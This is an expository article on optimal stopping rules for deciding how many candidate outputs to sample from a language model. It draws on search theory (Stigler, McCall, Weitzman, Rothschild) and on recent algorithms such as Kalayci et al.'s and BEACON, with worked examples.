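# When a language model should stop sampling: stopping rules for choosing among many candidate outputs

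## What a stopping rule decides

When a system samples several answers from a language model and keeps one, a stopping rule determines, from the results so far, whether to draw another. A language model, which is a program that continues text, usually gives different answers when run twice on the same prompt, so a developer can run it many times and keep the best one. Each run costs money and takes time, and the model can always produce another answer. The field of optimal stopping studies such choices. Ferguson's lecture notes *Optimal Stopping and Applications* define it as choosing when to act, as random quantities are observed one by one, to maximize an expected payoff or minimize an expected cost. The field began with Abraham Wald's work on statistical tests that examine data as they arrive.

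### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and software called the decoder picks the next one at random according to those probabilities. The decoder adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. A different token early on changes the probabilities of every later token, so two answers can diverge within a sentence and end in different code or a different number. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of only 20 tokens.

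A setting called temperature controls how much the decoder's choice of tokens varies. Near zero, the decoder nearly always takes the most probable token, so a second run adds little or nothing. Higher settings give rare tokens more of a chance. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, explains that drawing an answer token by token amounts to drawing a whole answer from the model's probability distribution over complete answers. If the model, prompt and temperature stay fixed, each complete output (a "candidate" from here on) is therefore an independent draw from the same distribution. The hundredth candidate is no better on average than the first, because the first ninety-nine have no effect on it, so more sampling improves only the best candidate in the collection.

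### Picking the winner

To benefit from a good candidate, the system has to recognize it. This is easy when the task has a verifier, a check that passes or fails each candidate. Unit tests do this for programs, and proof checkers such as Lean do it for formal mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an open coding model of that time on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. With one attempt per issue, the model solved 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56%.

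Most prompts have no such check. Nobody can run unit tests on a condolence letter. Developers then use a reward model, a second model that reads the prompt and a candidate and returns a number, the score. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or an automatic judge has marked the better one. The usual training formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

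P(A is preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 40 and 41, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. So a score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against confusing the two. An answer that scores 7 on one prompt also need not be better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

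Reward models also make plain mistakes. In most of the benchmark built by Malik and colleagues, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The top model in their table averaged 84.1 across six domains, but scored only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

Best-of-n, the simplest way to use a reward model, samples n candidates, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Self-consistency needs no reward model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 reasoned answers to each question and returned the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single answer generated by always taking the most probable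 token. They suggest that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For open-ended text, someone would first have to define what it means for two answers to agree.

### The standard problem

Best-of-n fixes n before the first candidate exists. A stopping rule leaves n open. In the standard version of the problem, candidates arrive one at a time with scores X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, all independent draws from the same distribution, and each draw costs an amount c. The system may stop after any draw and return the best candidate so far, including one from much earlier. That freedom to go back is called recall. Stopping after N draws pays

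max(X₁, …, X_N) − cN,

and the best rule is the one with the highest expected payoff. N is itself random here, since it depends on how the scores turn out.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) sets up language-model sampling in this form, treating each generation as a closed box that costs something to open and holds a reward of unknown size. The mathematics is much older. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, lists papers on the same payoff from 1960 and 1961, and a chapter of his lecture notes, *Applications. Markov Models*, describes the problem as someone selling a house who pays for each new offer.

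Subtracting the cost of sampling from the score requires both to be in the same unit, but cost is measured in money and the score in reward-model points. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) replaces each score with its percentile, the chance that a fresh candidate for the same prompt would score lower. A cost of 0.01 then means that a sample has to add one percentile point to be worth drawing. This makes the scale the same for every prompt, but somebody still has to decide how much money a percentile point is worth, because theorems about stopping don't determine that value.

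### Why each further sample adds less

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of N samples is N/(N+1), which is 0.5 for one sample, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. The Nth sample adds 1/(N(N+1)) on average, which is about 0.009 for the tenth and 0.0001 for the hundredth. Converting scores to percentiles turns any continuous distribution into this one, so with any reward model that gives continuous scores, the best of nine candidates will on average outscore 90% of new ones.

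Raw scores often have no maximum. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N scores is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so it rises without limit as N grows, but more and more slowly.

| Samples | Expected best, uniform scores | Expected best, normal scores (standard deviations above the mean) | √(2 log N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
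| 100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

The formula gives values that are too high at every likely sample size, but its curve has the right shape. Going from one sample to ten gains 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more samples and gains 0.61.

Once each sample carries a penalty, this curve determines the best fixed number of samples, n. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per sample. The ninth sample raises the expected best score by 1/90, which is slightly more than the penalty, but the tenth raises it by only 1/110. The best fixed n is therefore 9, with an expected payoff of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 raises the best n only to 31. A rule that looks at the scores as they come in can do better than any fixed n. It can stop early if the second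 candidate scores 0.97, since the other seven would add too little on average to justify their penalty, and it can draw a tenth if the first nine all score low.

Experiments also show this flattening, though the arithmetic of the maximum explains only part of it. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports best-of-n accuracy at 32, 64 and 128 samples with several small open models as judges. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, one judge (Qwen3-4B-Think) reached 70.0%, 72.6% and 72.4%, and another (Llama3.1-8B-Instruct) reached 46.7%, 48.0% and 45.2%. Quadrupling the number of samples made little difference. The judges may well be the reason, because Brown and colleagues found that correct candidates can keep appearing long after the selected answers stop improving. When they sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a similar set of problems, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate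 rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain when majority voting or a reward model picked the answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### What an unlimited supply changes

A sampler does not run out of candidates, unlike an employer, who eventually runs out of applicants, or a house seller, who may run out of buyers. Kalayci and colleagues therefore model the supply as infinitely many identical boxes. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every sequence some probability above zero would solve every problem with unlimited samples. In practice, the number of samples needed can be very large. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from each of eight Pythia models, an older open family, on a set of programming-contest problems, and none of the samples solved a problem.

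A model can always draw another sample, so something else has to end the search. If sampling took no time or compute and the score were perfectly reliable, there would be no right moment to stop, because the best score so far can never fall. *Applications. Markov Models* includes a proof that if each draw carries a fixed positive penalty, and the positive part of the scores has a finite average, the payoff eventually falls without limit, so never stopping is the worst choice. A hard budget works like a penalty that is zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it. Even without a penalty, a search can end because a candidate is good enough or because the score is no longer reliable. The top scorer in a huge pool may owe its place to the reward model's errors, and choosing from even more candidates can then make the true quality worse.

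### Why the 37% rule does not apply

The best-known result about stopping comes from the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and can rank each only against those already seen. The employer must accept or reject each applicant on the spot, and succeeds only by hiring the best of them all. The best strategy is to automatically reject an initial group, then accept the first applicant who is better than everyone in that group.

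For a long list, the strategy is most likely to succeed when the initial group is about 37% of the list, and its chance of success is then also about 37%. To derive this, let x be the initial group's share of the list, and suppose the best applicant comes later, at a point t, also measured as a share of the list. The strategy succeeds only when the best of the applicants before t was in the initial group, which has probability x/t. Averaging over all positions of t gives a success probability of −x log x, which is highest at x = 1/e, where it also equals 1/e.

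None of the secretary problem's assumptions carry over to a language model. The list of candidates has no set end, so a rule that rejects the first 37% would never stop rejecting. Scores show how much better one candidate is than another, not only how they rank. Rejected candidates can also be saved and chosen later, while the secretary problem assumes they are lost. Ferguson illustrates that assumption with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who was looking for a second wife among eleven women and went back to the fourth after meeting the fifth, only to be turned down.

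Using the rule anyway wastes samples. With a limit of 100 samples and scores uniform between 0 and 1, a sampler following the rule discards the first 37, takes the next one that beats them all, and settles for the last if none does. It draws about 74 samples on average and returns a candidate with an expected score of 0.80. Best-of-4 has the same expected score. The rule is designed to maximize the chance of picking the single best candidate rather than the average score, but a sampler that draws all 100 and then chooses gets the best one every time.

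Ferguson complained in 1989 that costly search problems were "still being confused with the secretary problems", and proposed keeping the name for problems where the payoff depends only on ranks. This difference in payoff matters most here. Recall, the option to go back to an earlier candidate, matters less than it seems to, because the best rule for the standard search problem never uses it when the searcher knows the distribution.

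The remaining grounds for stopping are price, sufficiency and agreement. A rule based on price stops when the expected improvement from one more sample is worth less than the sample costs. This happens once the best score so far reaches a level called the reservation value. A rule based on sufficiency stops at the first candidate that meets a "good enough" standard, however that standard was set. A rule based on agreement stops when so many sampled answers match that more votes are unlikely to change the winner.

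## The reservation value when the distribution is known

Economists developed the price-based rule while studying shoppers and job seekers. In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) asked how many sellers a buyer should visit when sellers charge different prices for the same good. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers asked between $2,350 and $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. Stigler concluded that the buyer should keep adding sellers until the expected saving from one more visit falls to the cost of the visit. In his simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and the other half ask $3. The expected lowest price is then $2.50 with one quote, $2.25 with two, $2.125 with three and $2.0625 with four.

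A buyer who collects a fixed number of quotes and takes the lowest is using best-of-n. Suppose each seller is equally likely to ask $2 or $3, and each quote takes 10 cents' worth of the buyer's time. The best fixed plan is then to collect three quotes, for an expected total of $2.425. But if the first seller asks $2, the plan still requires two more visits that can't lower the price. A buyer who instead stops at the first $2 quote needs two quotes and spends $2.20 in total, on average.

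McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, modeled unemployed workers with a rule that can end the search early. Wage offers arrive one at a time from a known distribution, and each costs the worker c to obtain. The worker accepts the first offer above a critical value, at which the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost. McCall described this as an application of known results, since mathematicians had already solved the problem.

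Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended the rule to options that differ from one another. In his problem, Pandora faces closed boxes, each with a random reward and its own opening fee. She may open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the best reward she has found. Weitzman calls a box's reservation value its "reservation price", and Kalayci and colleagues, who applied the problem to language models, call it the "fair-cap value".

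### The definition

Let V be the score of a fresh candidate and c the cost of drawing it, in the same unit. If the best score so far is t, one more draw improves it by V − t when V is higher and by nothing otherwise. The average of that gain is the expected improvement, and it shrinks as t rises. The reservation value is the t at which it has shrunk to the cost:

E[max(V − t, 0)] = c.

For any positive c, exactly one t solves this equation. The rule is to stop at the first candidate that scores at least t.

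The equation accounts for only one more draw, although a sampler that continues may make dozens. It is not obvious that looking one draw ahead should produce the best long-run plan, and Weitzman called this result remarkable. The proof for unlimited identical draws takes only a few lines.

### Why no rule does better

The argument below follows *House-Hunting Without Second Moments* by Ferguson and Klass (2010), who credit its central inequality to David Burdick. They assume the searcher can accept only the latest offer, but the same steps work when the searcher can also accept an earlier one. Let X₁, X₂, … be the scores, and let Mₙ be the best of the first n.

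1. The best score cannot exceed t by more than all the scores together exceed it. So

 Mₙ ≤ t + max(Mₙ − t, 0) ≤ t + the sum of max(Xᵢ − t, 0) over the first n draws.

2. Subtracting the cost of n draws from both sides, and giving each draw its own share of that cost, yields

 Mₙ − cn ≤ t + the sum of [max(Xᵢ − t, 0) − c] over the first n draws.

 By the definition of t, each bracket is zero on average.

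3. Each draw therefore acts like a fair bet, and no choice of when to leave the table makes a series of fair bets profitable. The formal version is Wald's equation: if the decision to stop uses only the draws made so far, the expected sum equals the average of one bracket times the expected number of draws. Here that product is zero, so no rule has an expected payoff above t.

4. Stopping at the first score of at least t achieves exactly this limit. Every earlier score was below t and adds nothing to the sum in step 1, while the last score is at or above t. Both inequalities become equalities, and the expected payoff is t.

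Step 3 assumes that the expected number of draws is finite. For rules where it isn't, Ferguson and Klass replace t with a slightly larger number. Each bracket is then negative on average, so the loss grows without limit if drawing never stops. They also found that when the scores have infinite variance, some rules have both an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss. The expected payoff of these rules doesn't exist, but their average result over many repetitions still falls towards minus infinity. This problem can't arise when the scores have an upper limit, as percentiles do.

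So t is both the threshold and the net value of the whole search. If the system already has an answer worth more than t, perhaps from a cheaper model, it should return that answer without sampling. McCall used the same comparison to explain why some workers stop looking for jobs. They stop because search costs are high enough that the reservation value falls below what they receive by staying unemployed.

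### Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1

For uniform scores, a new candidate exceeds t with probability 1 − t, and when it does, it does so by an average of (1 − t)/2. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − t)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives t = 1 − √(2c), the formula in *Applications. Markov Models* for c ≤ 1/2.

With c = 0.005, the threshold is 0.9. One candidate in ten reaches it, so the search takes 10 draws on average, at an average total cost of 0.05. The accepted candidate's value is between 0.9 and 1 and averages 0.95, which leaves an average net value of 0.90. The table compares this with other thresholds and with the best fixed budget.

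| Rule | Average draws | Average score returned | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Stop at 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| Stop at 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Stop at 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| Stop at 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| Always draw 13 | 13 | 0.929 | 0.065 | 0.864 |

The best fixed budget is 13, since a fourteenth draw would raise the expected best score by 1/210, slightly less than its cost. On average, this budget uses more samples than the threshold of 0.9 and returns a worse candidate.

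The two inequalities in step 1 account for the whole gap of 0.036. In about a quarter of searches, all 13 candidates score below 0.9 and the sampler stops too early, which lowers the average net value over all searches by 0.016. In many others, two or more candidates score above 0.9, and the sampler has generated all of them but can return only one. This waste lowers the average by another 0.020. A developer limited to 13 samples can avoid the waste by stopping as soon as a candidate reaches 0.9, which raises the net value to 0.884.

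Because percentile scores are uniform, the same threshold works for any reward model with continuous scores. If each sample lowers the payoff by half a percentile point, the rule is to stop at the first candidate in the top tenth.

### Long tails and pass/fail checks

In an exponential distribution, low scores are common and very high ones are rare, but there is no maximum. If the mean is m, a candidate beats t with probability e^(−t/m), and the average margin is m no matter how high t is. The expected improvement is m·e^(−t/m), and setting it equal to c gives

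t = m log(m/c),

where log is the natural logarithm and m is larger than c.

With m = 0.5 and c = 0.005, the mean and the cost per draw are the same as in the uniform example, but the threshold is 2.30 and the search takes 100 draws on average. The best fixed budget is also 100 draws, so both methods have an average total cost of 0.5. The threshold rule returns an average score of 2.80, compared with 2.59 for the fixed budget. The gain comes entirely from stopping searches that have already succeeded and using the saved draws on those that haven't.

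The expected number of draws is m/c, so the expected total cost is m regardless of the cost per draw, c. Halving c doubles the expected number of draws. With uniform scores, halving c reduces the expected total cost by about 30%, because a score near the maximum leaves little room for improvement.

When a verifier checks each candidate, the value is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let p be the chance of a pass. For t between 0 and 1, the expected improvement is p(1 − t), so

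t = 1 − c/p.

Weitzman gives the same formula with a reward R in place of 1. A success takes 1/p draws on average, so c/p is the expected cost of getting one. The sampler should draw until something passes if p is greater than c, and should never start if p is smaller than c, because t is then negative.

For instance, a 2% chance of success and a cost of 0.005 per draw give t = 0.75, with 50 draws on average. The best fixed budget, 69 draws, is worth 0.41, because it keeps drawing after a candidate has passed and stops without a success on about a quarter of the prompts. The reservation rule never gives up after a long run of failures, because it treats the 2% as known. After 200 failed draws, the next one still has a 2% chance of success and still costs 0.005, so it is as worthwhile as the first.

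### What a deadline changes

If the sampler can draw only a limited number of candidates, its threshold should stay the same even as it nears the limit, provided it can still choose an earlier candidate and every draw comes from the same distribution.

If the best score so far is below t, the expected gain from one more draw exceeds its cost, even if that draw is the last. If the best score is t or higher, the expected gain does not exceed the cost, and this stays true for later draws because the best score never falls. The same threshold therefore applies however many draws remain. If the sampler reaches the limit on draws, it returns the best candidate it has stored.

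*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, the next chapter of Ferguson's lecture notes, proves a general version. Suppose that once stopping is better than taking exactly one more step, it stays better whatever happens later. Then, under any finite limit on the number of steps, it is optimal to stop as soon as stopping is better. Russo's lecture notes *Optimal Stopping* (2023) reach the same conclusion for a seller who has a deadline and can keep earlier offers. The seller's cost of waiting is lost interest on the money, instead of a fee per offer.

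Without recall, rejecting a candidate means losing it, and the loss matters more when few chances remain to replace it. In the uniform example, a sampler with one draw left after the current candidate can expect 0.5 from that draw, minus its cost of 0.005, so it should accept anything above 0.495. The earlier thresholds are found by working backwards from this one. The threshold with k draws left is the expected value, net of cost, of taking the next draw and then either accepting it or continuing with k − 1 left.

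| Draws left after this one | Threshold without recall | Threshold with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.761 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.900 |

With an unlimited supply of draws, recall adds nothing, so the two columns agree. With at most ten draws, the search is worth 0.871 with recall and 0.839 without. A language-model sampler can keep its earlier candidates, so a system that lowers its threshold as its sample budget runs out would stop too soon.

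### Choosing among several models

Different models have different prices and score distributions. Weitzman's rule for this case is to compute a reservation value for each box from its own cost and distribution alone. Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation value first, works down the list, and stops when her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The proof, by induction on the number of closed boxes, shows that she can always improve on opening a lower-ranked box first.

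The option that is worth more alone is not always the one to research first. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But the company should research omega first and pay for alpha only if omega fails. Omega's reservation value is about 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8. Starting with omega gives an expected total of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

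This happens because the reservation value depends only on the upper end of a distribution. Making a box's poor outcomes worse doesn't change its reservation value, and spreading rewards out around the same average either raises it or leaves it the same. A higher sampling temperature that widened the spread of scores without lowering their average could therefore make a model more worth sampling, even if its typical answer didn't improve.

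For example, a small model might produce scores uniform between 0 and 1 at a cost of 0.005 per call, and a large model might produce scores uniform between 0.5 and 1 at a cost of 0.02 per call. For a single call, the large model is better, with a net value of 0.73 against 0.495. For repeated sampling, the small model is better because its reservation value is 0.9, against 0.859 for the large model. The large model is twice as likely to produce a score above 0.9, but it costs four times as much. When a verifier decides success, the best model is the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

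Unlike Pandora's boxes, a model can be called repeatedly. If each call is an independent draw, the option with the highest reservation value is always available, so the sampler never has a reason to switch to another. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci et al., 2026) proves that repeating this option until a result reaches its reservation value is optimal, even when the options are whole batches of calls. So if the distributions are known, it does not help to try a small model a few times and then switch to a larger one. That practice makes sense when calls are limited, or when the small model's failures are evidence that the prompt is hard.

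### The premises

Weitzman warned that the optimality of his rule "depends more crucially than might be supposed" on simplifying assumptions. Applied to language models, the rule assumes that each draw adds the same cost, candidates are independent, scores equal true value, and the distribution is known. If any of these assumptions fails, the right decision can change.

Longer answers cost more to generate, so the cost of a draw varies at random. Weitzman notes that random costs can be replaced by their average if they are independent of everything else. For identical draws, the proof above holds even if longer answers tend to score higher, because step 3 uses only the average of each bracket.

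A cost that changes during sampling is a bigger problem. Suppose the first draw costs 0.10 because the system has to process a long document, and later draws cost 0.005 because it can reuse that work. Scores are uniform, and the system already has an answer worth 0.6. At a cost of 0.10 the equation gives t = 0.553, so the sampler would keep its existing answer. But the first draw also makes the later draws available at 0.005 each, and the full search is worth 0.805.

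Dependence between candidates can make the rule sample too much or too little. At a temperature near zero, the second candidate may be a copy of the first. If the chance of passing is 50% and each draw costs 0.01, the equation gives t = 0.98, so the sampler continues after a failure even though every further copy will fail too. The opposite error can occur when there are ten possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and each attempt costs 0.15. An independent guess has an expected gain of 0.10, which is less than its cost, so the rule is never to start. But if the sampler can exclude answers that have already failed, it needs 5.5 attempts on average, and the search has an expected value of 0.175 after costs.

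Scores that differ from true value can make a losing search look profitable. Suppose a model writes a correct program 2% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones, so 6.9% of candidates pass. At a cost of 0.03 per draw, a sampler that treats every passing program as correct computes a reservation value of 0.57 and starts the search. But only 29% of passing programs are correct, so the search loses 0.145 on average. The sampler should not have started, because a true success rate of 2% is too low to justify a cost of 0.03 per draw.

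Of the premises, a known distribution is the one language-model developers are least likely to satisfy, since each new prompt has its own distribution of scores. McCall showed that workers who overestimate the wages on offer search for too long, and those who underestimate them stop too soon. In the uniform example, overestimating is the worse error. If a developer assumes all scores are 0.1 lower than they are, the sampler stops at 0.8 and loses only 0.025. If the developer assumes they are 0.1 higher, the threshold is 1.0 and the sampler never stops.

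An average over many prompts can mislead in the same way. Suppose the model passes 4% of the time on half of all prompts and never on the other half, with a cost of 0.005 per draw. The overall rate is 2%, and a sampler that uses this rate for every prompt will draw forever on the impossible ones. A sampler that accounts for the two kinds of prompt lowers its estimate of the chance that the prompt is solvable after each failure. After 48 failures, that chance is about 12%, so the next draw is no longer worth its cost and the sampler should stop.

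## Stopping while still learning the distribution

The last example assumed known values for how common each kind of prompt is and how often the solvable kind succeeds. In practice, much less is known when sampling begins, and a sampler can estimate the score distribution only by drawing from it. Each draw may supply a better answer, and it also changes the estimate of what later draws are worth.

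In *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, Rothschild (1974) thought it absurd to assume that shoppers know the distribution of prices they face. His shopper knows which prices are possible but not how common each one is. The shopper starts with a prior, a probability for each possible distribution, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every quote.

### When a better offer is a reason to continue

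A searcher who knows the distribution and would accept one offer would also accept any better one, but a searcher who is still learning the distribution may have to reject a better offer even though they would accept a worse one.

Suppose a shopper believes that either every store charges $30, or nine stores in ten charge $10 and the rest charge $20. Each visit costs $1. If the first store charges $30, no store is cheaper, so the shopper should buy. If the first store charges $20, nine in ten stores must charge $10, so another visit has a 90% chance of saving $10, for an expected saving of $9. The shopper should therefore refuse $20, despite being right to accept the higher price of $30.

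The same can happen with candidates from a language model. For example, every candidate might score 0.2 on some prompts, while on others 90% of candidates score 0.9 and 10% score 0.5. If each draw subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, the sampler should stop after a 0.2, because another draw can't improve the score, and continue after a 0.5, because the next draw raises the best score by 0.36 on average.

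Rothschild showed that the best rule for a shopper who is still learning the price distribution is not always to accept any price below a cut-off. In their survey *Search*, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) add that such exceptions are easy to construct. A cut-off rule is still best if the shopper has a Dirichlet prior. With this prior, the shopper gives each price a starting count, as if from earlier quotes, adds one each time that price appears, and uses its share of the total count as its probability. A $20 quote then makes $20 look more common and every other price less common, so it can't be a sign that $10 stores exist.

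Some results from the known-distribution case still hold when shoppers are learning the distribution. Cheaper search makes shoppers choosier whatever their prior. Rothschild credits Kohn and Shavell's *The Theory of Search* (1974) with the finding that shoppers who know the distribution hold out for a lower price when prices are more spread out. He showed that this also holds for shoppers with Dirichlet priors, but warned that the Dirichlet is a special case and expected other general results to be hard to prove.

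### Discouragement brings recall back

In Rothschild's model, shoppers who are still learning the price distribution become more willing to accept high prices if those are all they see. After a certain number of visits, every shopper has either bought or will accept any price.

Suppose candidates can score 0, 0.5 or 1, and the sampler starts with an imaginary count of one for each score. Each draw carries a penalty of 0.06. The first candidate scores 0.5, so the estimated chance of a 1 on the next draw is 1/4 and the expected improvement is 0.125. This exceeds the penalty, so the sampler continues. After n draws without a 1, the expected improvement is 0.5/(n + 3), which is 0.0625 after five draws and 0.056 after six. If none of the first six candidates scores 1, the sampler stops and returns the first candidate.

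McMillan and Rothschild point out that a searcher whose reservation value falls over time may want an offer it once refused. Recall is therefore useful to a sampler that is still learning the distribution, even with an unlimited supply of candidates.

### An upper bound on the reservation value

No stopping rule can do well on every distribution. After 100 scores of 0, a sampler can't distinguish a distribution in which every candidate scores 0 from one in which one candidate in 1,000 scores 10,000, because the second would also produce 100 zeros in a row about 90% of the time. Kalayci and colleagues therefore assume that the scores come from a known family of distributions, such as the exponential, and that the sampler has to learn only which member of the family produces them.

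The rule borrows the principle of optimism from research on slot-machine problems, where a gambler has to learn which machine pays best while playing. After every draw, the sampler computes an upper confidence bound on the reservation value, meaning the highest reservation value that fits the scores reasonably well. It stops when the best score so far reaches that bound. Optimism makes sense because continuing yields another score that can correct the estimate, while stopping too early leaves the mistake undetected.

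A sampler that checks the data after every draw needs an anytime-valid bound, meaning that with probability 1 − δ the bound holds at every number of draws at once, where δ is a small error rate the developer chooses. An ordinary 95% confidence interval covers only a single check, and repeated checks make it more likely that at least one interval is wrong.

For exponential scores, the bound puts an inflated mean into the earlier formula, t = m log(m/c). The sampler multiplies the average score so far by 1 + r, where

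r = the smaller of 1/2 and √[(6/n) · log(2n(n + 1)/δ)],

and n is the number of draws.

The regret theorem limits the learning rule's average loss relative to a sampler that knows the distribution. As long as the bound holds, the learning rule can't stop at a score below t, and its only mistake is to draw again when the best score already lies between t and the bound. Let w(n) be the largest possible gap between t and the bound after n draws. An unnecessary draw then loses at most w(n) times the probability that a new candidate scores t or more. The limit on the average loss is the sum, over all n, of this amount times the probability that the best of the first n − 1 scores falls in the gap.

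For exponential scores whose mean is at least e (about 2.72) times the cost of a draw, Kalayci and colleagues prove that this sum is at most the mean times a factor that depends on δ but not on the cost. As the cost falls toward zero, the value of the search grows without limit, so the loss shrinks as a share of that value.

The guarantee is weak for searches of ordinary length. In the earlier example, with a mean of 0.5 and a cost of 0.005, a sampler that knows the distribution has an expected net value of 2.30 and needs 100 draws on average. With δ = 0.05, r stays at its maximum of 1/2 for about the first 370 draws. Even if the average score equaled the true mean throughout, half the searches would run past 650 draws and cost more than 3.25. The theorem also excludes searches in which the bound fails, which can be up to 5% of them at this setting.

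### The version for reward models

Reward-model scores are not exponential, and their typical level varies from prompt to prompt. The practical algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues deals with both problems. After a minimum number of candidates, it repeats these steps following each draw:

1. Replace each score v with e^v, the quantity that appears in the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Find the median, and fit an exponential distribution to the amounts by which the upper half of the values exceed it. The lower half tells the sampler little about the chance of an outstanding candidate.
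3. Widen the fitted mean excess by a margin in both directions. The margin is √(log n · log(1/δ)/n).
4. Use the lower estimate to locate the 99th percentile of the scores. Call this benchmark score b.
5. Give each score v a value of 2e^v/(e^v + e^b), but never more than 1.
6. Use the upper estimate to compute the reservation value on this new scale, and stop if the best candidate's value reaches it.

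Step 5 makes a given cost mean the same thing on every prompt. A candidate at the benchmark is worth 1, one that scores a point lower is worth 0.54, and one that scores two points lower is worth 0.24. Kalayci and colleagues interpret this value as the chance that a user would accept the answer, though it is not a measured acceptance rate. Anything above the benchmark also counts as 1, so finding a candidate in the top 0.01% instead of the top 1% does not increase the value. Jacobson and colleagues use a percentile scale for the same purpose, and a variant of the algorithm takes a target quality instead of a cost.

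With δ = 0.05, the margin in step 3 is 17% after 650 draws, compared with 39% in the theorem. The narrower margin makes the algorithm usable, but the proof no longer covers it, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### Profit and equal-budget tests

Kalayci and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of two datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, and combined them with four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, giving 1,600 prompt-model-reward combinations, or profiles. They generated and scored 960 responses for each profile, then replayed the scores in 100 random orders to see where each rule would have stopped.

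The first experiment measured profit, meaning the value of the returned answer minus the total cost of sampling. Each sample cost between 0.0002 and 0.002 of the value of an accepted answer. The algorithm matched or beat the best fixed n on nearly all profiles. The comparison favored fixed n, because the experimenters chose the best n for each language model with hindsight, while the algorithm had to decide when to stop as it sampled. A developer who doesn't know the best n in advance would gain more by switching to the algorithm.

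For each prompt and sampling cost, the second experiment gave best-of-n the average number of samples the algorithm had used, then compared the two methods' highest scores, counting a tie as half a win. The algorithm won more than 54% of the time for most of the sampling costs tested, and it did best when the cost was low.

For budgets of ten or more, even a reservation rule that knew the distribution and used the same average number of draws would have a win rate of only roughly 61% on this test. It would win about 36% of comparisons, tie about half and lose the rest. With a win rate of 54%, the learning algorithm therefore gets a little over a third of the advantage over 50% that full knowledge would bring. Both experiments treat the reward model's score as the true quality, so the results don't reflect errors in that score.

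### BEACON and the normal model

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows Rothschild in starting from a prior. It assumes that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and it uses a prior that favors no particular values of either. The method needs three candidates before it can form an estimate. After that, it tracks only the best score so far, the estimated mean, and a measure of spread that includes the uncertainty in the estimates.

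Deciding whether to stop still requires looking ahead over every possible later draw, up to a maximum of 32, and repeating that calculation for each prompt would be slow. Wan and colleagues avoid this by standardizing the best score, subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. They then compute a single table that gives an index for each combination of standardized best score and number of draws taken. The index is the value of c at which stopping and continuing would be equally good if the spread were 1. After each draw, the sampler looks up the index and continues only if the index exceeds c divided by the spread.

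In one of the paper's examples, the first three scores are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91. In another, they are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.85. The standardized best scores are similar, at 0.87 and 0.81, but the spreads are 0.012 and 0.78. One more draw would improve the best score by about 0.005 on average in the first example and 0.32 in the second. If a draw is worth making only when the average improvement exceeds 0.02, the first search should stop and the second should continue.

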